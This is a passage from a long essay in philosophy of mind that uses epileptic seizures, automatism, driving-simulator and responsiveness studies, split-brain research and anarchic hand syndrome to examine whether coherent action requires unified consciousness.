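Penfield says the patients lose the ability to think, plan and decide. He doesn't mention any loss of sensation, and in his theory the sensory areas keep working. So the patients have clearly lost much of their access consciousness, but they may or may not have lost experience. The loss of access is enough to explain their rigid behaviour. A driver who goes through a red light may see it as vividly as ever, while the information fails to reach whatever would make him brake.

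Block doesn't claim to know that the patients have experiences. He allows that a loss of experience might cause the loss of access, in which case Searle's conclusion would still hold. But he calls this a bold hypothesis, and Penfield's cases can't support it. At best they show experience and access disappearing together, which would also happen if the loss of access caused the loss of experience or if the seizure caused both separately.

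Van Gulick's position is easier to defend if he claims less. He concluded from blindsight only that information must "normally" be represented in experience to guide voluntary action. That is a causal claim about human brains, and it allows exceptions. It still needs evidence that experience helps guide the action, not just that experience is usually present.

Searle had already replied to Block's general distinction, arguing that Block was confusing inattention with unconsciousness. Searle said that when he drives "on automatic pilot" he is still conscious of the road at the edge of his attention, and that if he were totally unconscious of it the car would crash. But he also accepts that a totally unconscious patient can drive home. Block thinks Searle has slipped between two senses of "conscious". The car stays on the road because the driver uses information about the road to steer, which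 is a matter of access. Experience that had no influence on the steering wouldn't help.

Searle could avoid the contradiction by saying that the patient gets home only by luck. The red lights and the streetlight make this somewhat plausible. But the cases would then show less of the complex, apparently goal-directed behaviour that interested Searle.

### Two drivers who aren't paying attention

Someone driving a familiar road while planning dinner and someone driving during a seizure may look the same through the windscreen. Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, ask why people hold the daydreamer responsible for what she does but tend to excuse the patient. They call the daydreamer's driving automatic and the patient's "automatistic". The daydreamer is conscious but has little or no experience of performing the practised action itself. In an automatism of the patient's kind,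 which also includes sleepwalking, the disruption of consciousness is general. (They distinguish this from a local automatism such as an anarchic hand, which affects only one kind of action in someone who is otherwise fully conscious.)

The two drivers behave differently when something unexpected happens. If the daydreamer meets roadworks, she immediately starts paying attention and decides what to do. She wasn't monitoring each turn of the wheel, but she was ready to take over. According to Levy and Bayne, someone obstructed during an automatism becomes confused and may become aggressive instead of regaining this kind of control, because the action was more or less programmed in advance.

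An automatic action can also be a good response to something new. In one of their examples, a child runs in front of a man's new Volvo, and he drives into an embankment before he has time to think. He hadn't planned this and was barely aware of the child before he acted, yet he did what a decent person would choose. So flexible behaviour doesn't always require conscious deliberation. It seems to require that the rest of what a person knows and cares about can affect the action. Bayne later called this central coordinating agency.

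This distinction is useful, but the evidence about obstructed automatisms is thin. Levy and Bayne rely on the published report of the Parks case, which has considerable problems as evidence. They also describe the alert driver as returning to "conscious control", which raises Block's question again. She regains the ability to use her knowledge in driving, but a delivery robot could similarly switch from a stored routine to its general planner. Levy and Bayne also do not assume that automatisms lack experience. They suggest that people in them may be in a state similar to non-REM dreaming.

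### Seizures at the wheel of a simulator

Driving simulators let researchers watch people drive during seizures without endangering anyone. In *Simulated driving in the epilepsy monitoring unit*, Kumar, Martin and colleagues (2022) recorded the brain activity of patients at a New Haven hospital as they used a driving simulator on a laptop. *Simulated Driving in the Epilepsy Monitoring Unit* (Kumar, Martin and Blumenfeld, 2020), an earlier summary of the project, explains that patients were told to try to keep driving if a seizure began. The researchers captured 51 seizures in 30 people. In the table below, focal seizures are those that begin in one hemisphere.

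| Type of seizure | Impaired driving |
|---|---|
| **Focal, with impaired consciousness or responsiveness** | 11 of 11 |
| **Focal, with neither impaired** | 0 of 10 |
| **Generalised bursts of spikes and waves, without abnormal movement** | 1 of 19 |
| **Tonic-clonic (convulsive) or myoclonic (jerking)** | 5 of 5 |

Across all seizure types, all 15 seizures with impaired consciousness impaired driving, and none of the 20 with spared consciousness did. Convulsions can't explain all of the impaired driving, because five of the 38 seizures without abnormal movement also impaired it.

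These results fit Penfield's driver, who kept going but drove badly, and they support claim C. They don't show that nobody could drive normally in this state. Even if the 15 seizures were independent of one another, the result would be compatible with normal driving in up to about 18% of such seizures. The researchers also judged driving and consciousness from the same videos and notes, and someone who looked vacant at the wheel might have seemed impaired on both counts. (The spike-and-wave bursts are typical of what doctors used to call petit mal. Searle and Van Gulick use that name for Penfield's cases, but the walker's seizures began in the temporal lobe, so the first row is closer to his.)

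Nilsson, Zelenika Zeba and colleagues (2026), in *Focal seizures during simulated driving*, tried to detect subtler seizures from eye movements and steering. In ten days with ten people who had frequent seizures, they recorded three definite seizures and one possible seizure, lasting between 6 and 16 seconds. None clearly affected the person's driving. This may be partly because only one of the ten had ever held a driving licence and mistakes were common anyway, and partly because the seizures were so short. At 50 km/h a car travels about 170 metres in 12 seconds, and on most roads a driver can cover that distance without deciding anything.

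Two of the drivers pulled over and stopped. One did so immediately after the abnormal brain activity ended, and reported obscured vision and a loss of focus, followed by confusion and nausea. Levy and Bayne's alert driver can do this sort of thing too, but this driver did it after her seizure had finished. The other let go of the wheel about 4.5 seconds into a seizure but mentioned only being tired, and the stop looked much like the end of earlier sessions.

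### Asking questions during a seizure

Driving is a test of only one skill. To measure a broader range, a group at Yale developed the Responsiveness in Epilepsy Scale, a set of questions and commands that staff give as soon as a seizure starts. Collecting data this way is slow. *Impaired consciousness in epilepsy investigated by a prospective responsiveness in epilepsy scale* reported 59 seizures in 1,420 hours of monitoring, about one a day. People who responded worst during a seizure also tended to remember least afterwards.

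Cunningham, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Partial seizures show bimodal distribution of impaired consciousness*, studied 83 focal seizures in 30 people. On the first question, scored from 0 (no response) to 4 (normal response), 75 of the 83 seizures received either 0 or 4. The first score also predicted the later ones. People with brain injuries had much more evenly spread scores on similar tests, so the scale itself probably doesn't produce the pattern. Most of these seizures seem to have either removed responsiveness entirely or left it intact.

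This fits poorly with the picture of a patient who loses only flexibility. But the scale measures responses to an examiner, not routines that a person continues on their own. Penfield's walking patient might have scored 0 while making his way through a crowd. The results show that patients often lose all ability to respond to new requests, as we would expect from Penfield's theory of a single planning mechanism.

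Other patients keep part of this ability. Choo, Shon and colleagues (2025), in *Preserved ictal responsiveness in right mesial temporal lobe epilepsy*, studied 49 people whose seizures began in the inner part of the right temporal lobe. Sixteen of them could still do at least one of four things during their automatisms: remember words or objects, say where they were or what time it was, understand spoken commands, or carry out movements on request. Three people kept one of these abilities, six kept two, five kept three, and two kept all four.

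Intermediate states may look more common here because Choo and colleagues counted separate abilities, while Cunningham and colleagues graded the answer to one question. The side of the brain affected may matter too, because all 49 people used mainly the left hemisphere for language, so a seizure on the right could leave speech comparatively intact.

Repetitive, apparently mindless movement is therefore a poor sign that someone is unconscious. *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), the current international system, describes a woman of 28 who chews and handles nearby objects during seizures, yet can respond and afterwards recalls what happened. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* describes a man who punched, kicked and screamed for almost a minute. He didn't answer when people called to him, but the seizure had disrupted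 his speech. He responded to non-verbal cues and remembered the episode.

The international system classifies consciousness as impaired if a person's responsiveness during the seizure or later recall of it is impaired at all. Beniczky and colleagues warn doctors to check whether paralysis or a failure to understand language explains a lack of response, and whether an isolated loss of memory explains a lack of recall. The international system's definition is sensible for choosing a treatment, but it can't establish step 1 of Searle's argument, because it would count as impaired someone who experienced a whole seizure and forgot it, or someone who remembered all of it but had responded slowly.

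Johanson, Valli and Revonsuo (2011), in *How to Assess Ictal Consciousness?*, recommend distinguishing the level of consciousness during a seizure from its contents, and review ways of asking patients about both. Asking is especially difficult when a seizure involves the hippocampus, as many temporal lobe seizures do, because the patient may not remember what happened. A patient who recalls nothing is then weak evidence that there was no experience, as with surgical patients given drugs that block memory.

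### A seizure that puts other areas to sleep

Brain recordings might avoid the problem of memory, but they also raise the question of why a seizure confined to one part of the brain so often impairs consciousness. *Impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures* (2010) describes this as a long-standing puzzle. Many people with damage or disease in both temporal lobes remain conscious.

Part of the answer seems to lie outside the temporal lobe. *Ictal neocortical slowing in temporal lobe epilepsy* analysed 31 seizures in 11 people who had electrodes inside their skulls. On the side where the seizure began, the temporal lobe showed the fast, spiky activity typical of seizures. The frontal cortex on both sides, and the parietal cortex on the same side, showed large, irregular slow waves. These areas were not having a seizure, and their activity was more like that of deep sleep or coma.

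According to the "network inhibition hypothesis", a seizure in the temporal lobe suppresses the deeper structures that normally keep the cortex awake. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* adds that the seizure may do this both by inhibiting these structures and by cutting off signals that excite them. Van Gulick similarly blamed a loss of function in the higher brain stem. But we would expect a loss of arousal to weaken attention, decision-making and perhaps experience together, so we can't tell from this which of them the missing flexibility depended on.

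Experiments on mice show the same kind of weakening in more detail. In *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model*, thirsty mice learned to lick for water when they heard a sound. During seizures, their maximum licking rate in response to the sound fell by a little under half, from about 10.8 licks a second to 5.8, and the first lick came 0.65 seconds after the sound instead of 0.17. Licking just before the sound, which suggests that a mouse is anticipating it, fell by about two-thirds, from 1.24 licks a second to 0.44. Like the volunteers who stopped squeezing with each breath, the mice seem to have lost more initiative than responsiveness, although the two licking rates may not be comparable.

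In *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, Bartolomei and Naccache (2011) use global workspace theory to suggest a different mechanism for these abrupt losses of consciousness. On this account, distant brain areas linked by the workspace become so tightly synchronised that they can no longer exchange useful information.

*Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* (El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues, 2022) measured one consequence that both accounts would predict. The study used permutation entropy, which depends on the order of successive values in a recording. Three different values can come in six orders. If all six are equally common, the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A slow, smooth wave mostly rises or falls steadily, so only two orders are common and the entropy is close to 1 bit.

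The researchers examined 36 seizures in 16 people and rated consciousness from tests staff gave at the time. Consciousness was preserved in 9 seizures, moderately altered in 7 and profoundly altered in 20. Complexity fell mainly in the temporal lobes when consciousness was preserved, but across much of both hemispheres when it was profoundly altered, including areas that combine information from several senses. One cut-off separated these two groups perfectly, but the researchers had chosen it using the same seizures, so it may separate new seizures less well. Some patients also had few electrodes in the parietal cortex, one of the areas most important to both theories.

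Choo and colleagues scanned patients' brains after at least 24 hours without a seizure. People who stopped responding during seizures had lower glucose use towards the back of the outer temporal lobe than people who kept responding, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in the frontal or parietal cortex. These results need not conflict with the evidence above, because scans taken between seizures could show which brains were vulnerable but not which areas slowed down once a seizure began.

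Slow waves in the frontal cortex would explain why Penfield's patients couldn't make new decisions. The slow waves are weaker evidence that the patients experienced nothing, since most sleepwalkers report some experience despite similar slow waves. In sleepwalkers, the signs of experience were at the back of the brain. Seizures that slow the frontal cortex but leave the back of the brain awake would therefore be the most informative to study, provided they also spared enough of the hippocampus for the patient to remember what happened.

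## What happens when control of one body is divided?

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. This keeps seizures from spreading between the hemispheres, but it also cuts the main route by which they exchange information. Unlike sleepwalkers and people having a seizure, these "split-brain" patients are awake and can answer questions, and nobody doubts that they have experiences. It is unclear whether those experiences still belong together, and so whether one body can act coherently without phenomenal unity.

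### A key and a ring

The first patients seemed so normal after recovering that the neuroscientist Roger Sperry wondered what the corpus callosum was for. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he then studied cats and monkeys. Animals with the same operation also behaved normally, except in tests he devised that sent information to one hemisphere at a time.

In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found ways to present information to one hemisphere of a person's brain at a time. Each hemisphere receives visual signals from the opposite side of the point where the person is looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If a word appears on one side for a tenth of a second, the person can't move her eyes in time to send it to both hemispheres.

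Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, describes a typical result. The experimenters flashed "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient said that she had seen "ring" and denied seeing any other word. When they asked her to find the object by touch with her left hand, she picked out a key, although a ring and a keyring were also there. When they asked what she had found, she said a ring.

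Another patient, known as Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and couldn't say why. Donald and Valerie MacKay taught him a guessing game in which a digit appeared on the left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. This looks like two people helping each other, but Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers who disagree about what such results mean.

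### Ordinary life

Nobody has observed patients' daily lives in much detail, but outside the laboratory they behave in a socially ordinary way and say they feel unchanged. This may be partly because people move their eyes several times a second, so both hemispheres soon receive much the same information.

Some patients' hands do conflict, mostly soon after surgery. One hand may undo a button the other has just fastened. *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity* lists a hand that acts against its owner's wishes among several problems that can follow the operation, and notes that many of these improve without treatment, for reasons nobody understands.

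Even in the laboratory, the division is incomplete. Patients generally can't tell whether two letters, digits or colours on opposite sides of a screen match, and Corballis (2010) found that the same is true of features as basic as brightness and size. But they can judge whether two slanting lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. They can also tell whether a dot on one side followed by a dot on the other looked like one dot moving.

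Every patient researchers have tested can also report whether and where something appeared, anywhere in view. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest that earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant only that they couldn't identify or name what was there.

### Higher, but not different

In 1990 Justine Sergent reported a stranger combination of abilities. She flashed two numerals at once, one to each hemisphere, and patients answered by pushing a lever with either hand. Hurley describes three of the experiments:

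| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| **Are the numbers the same or different?** | No better than chance |
| **Which number is higher?** | Highly accurate, without hesitation |
| **Which is higher, or are they equal?** | Well above chance, though less accurate |

An hour after answering the third question, the same patients still could not say whether numbers were the same or different. This is puzzling because if 7 is higher than 6, they must be different numbers. Sergent suggested that the hemispheres share information about quantity but not about which numeral is present. Hurley thought the results suggested that a person's consciousness might be partly unified, although she acknowledged that Sergent's claims were about information. She proposed asking for both judgements at once, to see whether patients would contradict themselves or learn to give consistent answers.

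Guessing might explain some of the accuracy. Suppose a patient's answer depends on only one of the two numerals, and the numerals are different digits from 1 to 9. A 9 is always higher, and a 7 is higher than six of the eight other digits. Someone who answers "mine is higher" for 6 or more and "mine is lower" for 4 or less, and guesses for 5, will be right 78% of the time. Knowing one numeral doesn't help in deciding whether the two match, so this strategy would produce the difference between the first two results, but it wouldn't allow anyone to recognise equal pairs.

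The evidence that the hemispheres share abstract information also came largely from two patients, N.G. and L.B., and L.B. was unusually capable. Other researchers therefore tried tasks modelled on Sergent's with three patients from a different group, J.W., V.P. and D.R. The results didn't confirm the sharing, and Reuter-Lorenz and Miller reject Sergent's claim in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*. Her results are so far a weak basis for conclusions about split-brain patients in general.

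Silent counting may also have helped L.B. He could name a numeral from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers, and he explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, call this cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes on information without a direct connection by causing something the other can detect, such as a small movement of the eyes or face. Sergent had designed her experiments to prevent visible signals of this kind, but nobody knows whether L.B.'s signal was a slight muscle movement or something inside his brain.

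### Answering with either hand

On the textbook account, a split-brain patient can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in words. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested this with two patients whose scans showed a completely cut corpus callosum. As expected, the patients couldn't compare things across the two sides. But they knew when something had appeared on either side, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or in words.

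Performance still depended on where a picture appeared. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and much better at naming pictures on the right, but how he responded made no difference to either. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017), in *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited*, call this "conscious unity, split perception". On their view, one conscious agent controls the whole body but receives visual information that the brain hasn't combined, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture.

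Volz and colleagues think three other mechanisms could explain the results:

- **Cross-cueing.** Patients have years after surgery to learn to pick up tiny signals. A slight eye movement can indicate where something is much more easily than what it is.
- **Control of the hand on the same side.** Each hemisphere has some control over the nearer hand, especially for simple pointing. The hemisphere that received the image may therefore have directed either hand.
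- **Connections below the cortex.** The operation spares routes through the midbrain that carry rough information about location.

J.W.'s drawings show how a hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side of the body can look like shared knowledge. When "bow" and "arrow" appeared on opposite sides, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. When "hot" appeared on the left and "dog" on the right, the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never the food. Each word had influenced the hand in turn, but he didn't need to understand the two together to make the drawings.

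Control of the hand can't explain how patients described things on the left in words, so cross-cueing is the more important objection there. Cross-cueing should take time, and in a 1971 experiment patients took 200–300 milliseconds longer to name one of two possible numbers when it appeared on the left. Pinto and colleagues found no reliable delay when patients pointed to a location, but they didn't report response times for spoken answers, which would be the most useful.

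Pinto and colleagues also relied on confidence, which they took as a sign of conscious perception. Even on trials where patients felt sure, they did equally well with every kind of response. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, D.D.C., who matched images across the two sides very poorly but was confident about his answers. This is a reason to be careful about treating confidence as a sign of conscious perception. When the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from both sides. The study treats this as a slow, conscious route between the hemispheres, but working slowly also leaves more time for cross-cueing.

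### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave the textbook tests to four new patients. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum. The fourth, B.T., still had about a centimetre of it at the back, in the splenium. The surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because an artery was becoming congested (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*).

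| Task | B.T. | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Show where a finger was touched, same hand** | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| **Show the matching place on the other hand** | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| **Name an object in the right hand** | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| **Name an object in the left hand** | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

T.J. insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand. Yet she could show exactly where they touched that hand, as long as she answered with the same hand.

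Bekir and colleagues conclude that the three patients with a complete cut showed no sign of unified control, and that cross-cueing may explain what Pinto and colleagues saw. The tests with touch support the first conclusion well, particularly for T.J. But some tests had so few trials that a score well above the guessing average still counts as chance performance. N.R. named three of five objects in the left hand, when guessing would average one. These three patients were also tested 6 to 34 months after surgery, and cross-cueing may take longer to learn. In the visual tests, patients reported how many fingers the experimenter was holding up, not where something was, so the study didn't repeat the task on which Pinto's patients did best.

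B.T. surprised the researchers more, because they had expected his surviving fibres to carry little besides visual information. He did as well as people with an intact corpus callosum on tests of vision, touch, language and arranging blocks. Earlier patients with only the splenium left had shown some disconnection when researchers tested them within months of surgery, but Bekir's team first tested B.T. almost six years afterwards. His brain may have slowly rerouted information through the remaining fibres.

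Scans support this. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together. Activity was widely coordinated between the hemispheres in patients who still had some fibres of the corpus callosum, including B.T., but this coordination was severely disrupted in patients with a complete cut. All the patients still had the connections below the cortex, so those connections can't be enough to replace the corpus callosum. Simulated cuts in healthy people's brain networks, reported in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025), support the same conclusion.

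Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that a connected section at the back of the brain might be all that unified conscious experience needs. The tests don't establish this, because they show only that B.T. can use information from both hemispheres together, which is access unity. He probably has phenomenal unity too, but the only reason to think so is that he behaves like people who are assumed to have it.

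### How many streams of experience?

The patient who found a key and said "ring" presumably had access to each word, but never to both together. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what this implies for her experience.

Volz and colleagues think each hemisphere has its own stream of experience. In one of the experiments they cite, split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was spread over both sides as when it was all on one side, while healthy people were no faster. In another, patients remembered two visual sequences at once, one on each side, which healthy people couldn't do.

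These results show that the hemispheres process images separately, but separate processing isn't enough to show separate experiences. De Haan and colleagues note that even healthy people track moving objects on the left and right independently, yet seem to experience them all together.

Lövgren argues more directly, by contrasting the patient's search for a key with blindsight. A thirsty patient with blindsight won't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of her view, whereas this patient understood a word, worked out how the object would feel and chose it from several others. Lövgren infers that she experienced both words, and that the best explanation for her inability to use them together is that she didn't experience them together. The argument relies on a link between access and experience, so Block's warning about inferring one from the other applies to it. Lövgren also limits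 the argument to the case where the patient is a single subject, because if there were two subjects, their experiences would be separate just as yours and mine are.

Bayne and Chalmers once suggested that a patient might experience both words together, in one stream, but be unable to report or use them together. Pinto and colleagues defend a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayne later gave up the suggestion, partly because behaviour would then tell us almost nothing about whether experience was divided. Anyone who rejects the key and the ring as evidence of division will find it hard to say what evidence would count.

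Bayne now favours a single stream of consciousness that moves between the hemispheres, depending on which one has attention. Hurley reports an observation by Colwyn Trevarthen that fits this view. A patient preparing to respond with his left hand to an object on his right said that the object vanished the moment his hand began to move. In *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (1987), Gazzaniga found that attention remains largely integrated after surgery, even though perception is divided.

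If attention moves back and forth, however, a patient should sometimes notice that what she sees now conflicts with what she saw a moment ago. Patients rarely do, and Bayne regards this as the most serious problem for his view. Christopher Hill adds that attending to one place mostly suppresses attention to nearby places on the same side, so the hemispheres may not compete in the way Bayne's view requires.

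Split-brain patients may be a real example of partial unity, as in Hurley's three-experience case. Lockwood discusses a patient who was embarrassed by a mildly pornographic picture shown on the left but couldn't say why. If the embarrassment arose below the cortex, it could have been joined both to the sight of the picture and to whatever the patient was thinking on the speaking side. But the patient might instead have had two exactly similar feelings of embarrassment, one in each stream. Bayne replies that one subject can't have two simultaneous experiences with the same content. Lockwood came to think that the evidence couldn't settle the matter.

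Lockwood took partial unity seriously mainly because of a thought experiment. If a surgeon cut the corpus callosum one fibre at a time, it seems that one consciousness would gradually become two, and partial unity would describe the stages in between. The case of B.T. makes this gradual change less certain. He lost most of these fibres without any detectable loss of integration, and Bekir and colleagues suggest that integration may collapse only when the number of fibres falls below a threshold. Cutting them one at a time might therefore divide experience quite suddenly, although B.T. also had years to recover.

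The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that each hemisphere of a split-brain patient supports its own conscious thinker, but that the patient is one person. Neither thinker regards itself as distinct from the other, and each thinks of the whole human being as "I". This explains why patients feel unchanged and live ordinary lives. Korsgaard similarly based the unity of a person on action rather than experience. But Schechter's account of experience agrees with the two-stream view and faces the same objections.

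Some philosophers combine these positions, for example by claiming that experience divides in the laboratory and reunites outside it. They have to explain how it can reunite when the connection between the hemispheres stays cut. Hurley argued that the loop between movement and sensation can join the hemispheres from outside the brain.

De Haan and colleagues agreed that the evidence doesn't yet settle the question. They suggested asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to answer by imagining something that a scan could detect in each hemisphere. Two independent choosers would agree by chance in about 5 of 20 trials. If the hemispheres agreed that rarely, it would be hard to maintain that one agent was choosing. Agreement in 18 trials would be harder to interpret, because the hemispheres might have exchanged cues or might share the same habits.

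### A hand that acts by itself

People with anarchic hand syndrome lose control of one hand without losing much else. The hand grasps doorknobs, lifts a cup of tea the patient knows is too hot, or seizes the steering wheel while the patient is driving. Patients often use the other hand to hold it back. They say it "has a mind of its own" or won't do what they want, and they seem to learn what it is doing by watching it, as they would with someone else's actions.

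Bayne associates anarchic hand syndrome with damage to the corpus callosum and to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* describes a child whose corpus callosum wasted away after a bleed, leaving some fibres only at its two ends. Elsewhere, the only connection that had clearly weakened was between matching areas at the top of the frontal lobes. Unlike B.T., this child had the syndrome even though some fibres survived in the splenium, so the location of the damage and the time since the injury may both matter.

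An anarchic hand's movements clearly have goals, since turning a doorknob takes a well-aimed reach and a suitable grip. But Bayne denies that there is an agent behind them, because he thinks the sight of an object triggers them regardless of what the patient knows or wants. Someone reaching for a doughnut would stop if told it was poisoned. As far as Bayne knows, this news wouldn't stop an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to restrain it, perhaps by sitting on it. He cites no experiment that tests this.

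His argument also assumes that the agent is the person speaking. That is reasonable when the corpus callosum is intact. But when it is badly damaged, the hand might be insensitive to what the speaker knows and still be sensitive to information in the other hemisphere. The left hand that found the key was responding to the meaning of a word the patient denied seeing.

Flashing a warning such as "hot" in the patient's left visual field, so that it reached only the right hemisphere, would help decide between these possibilities. If the left hand stopped reaching for the cup, more than the sight of the cup would be guiding it, and the case for a second agent would be stronger. If the hand carried on, it would be a good example of behaviour that is goal-directed but rigid, as claim C predicts for behaviour without consciousness. The patient could not tell us in either case whether there was any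 experience behind the movement, because her speech would come from the left hemisphere.

### What keeps one body acting as one?

A split brain can still coordinate a body partly because many of the body's controls are outside the cortex. The superior colliculus, which Merker thinks selects where an animal looks next, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends signals back to both. If something moves on the left, the colliculus can turn the eyes and head towards it, and both hemispheres then receive the image. Korsgaard's tug on the neck works similarly.

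These lower routes carry limited information. Myers (1984) found that patients could sometimes describe the category, context or emotional tone of something on the left without being able to say what it was. Myers concluded that the brainstem passes on associations and information about orientation but not names. Walking through a doorway mostly requires information about where things are, which helps explain why patients manage it easily but can't combine "key" and "ring".

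The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that only placental mammals have extensive direct links between the hemispheres. Reptiles and fish have very few, yet they generally behave as single agents. This shows that an animal doesn't need a corpus callosum to act as a single agent, though it doesn't show that these animals have divided experience.

If the two-stream view is right, split-brain patients can coordinate their actions without phenomenal unity, because the two streams share a brainstem, a body and surroundings, and because patients learn to use cues. If experience stays unified after the operation, patients coordinate their actions despite losing access unity, and their cases can't show what happens without phenomenal unity. On both views, agential unity is mostly intact in daily life and weakens when a task requires information that only one hemisphere has.

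The two-stream view would also count against claim A, that coherent action needs a single perspective, at least if a perspective has to be one experienced whole. It wouldn't refute claim B, that a single perspective needs consciousness, because the patient's two perspectives would both be conscious.
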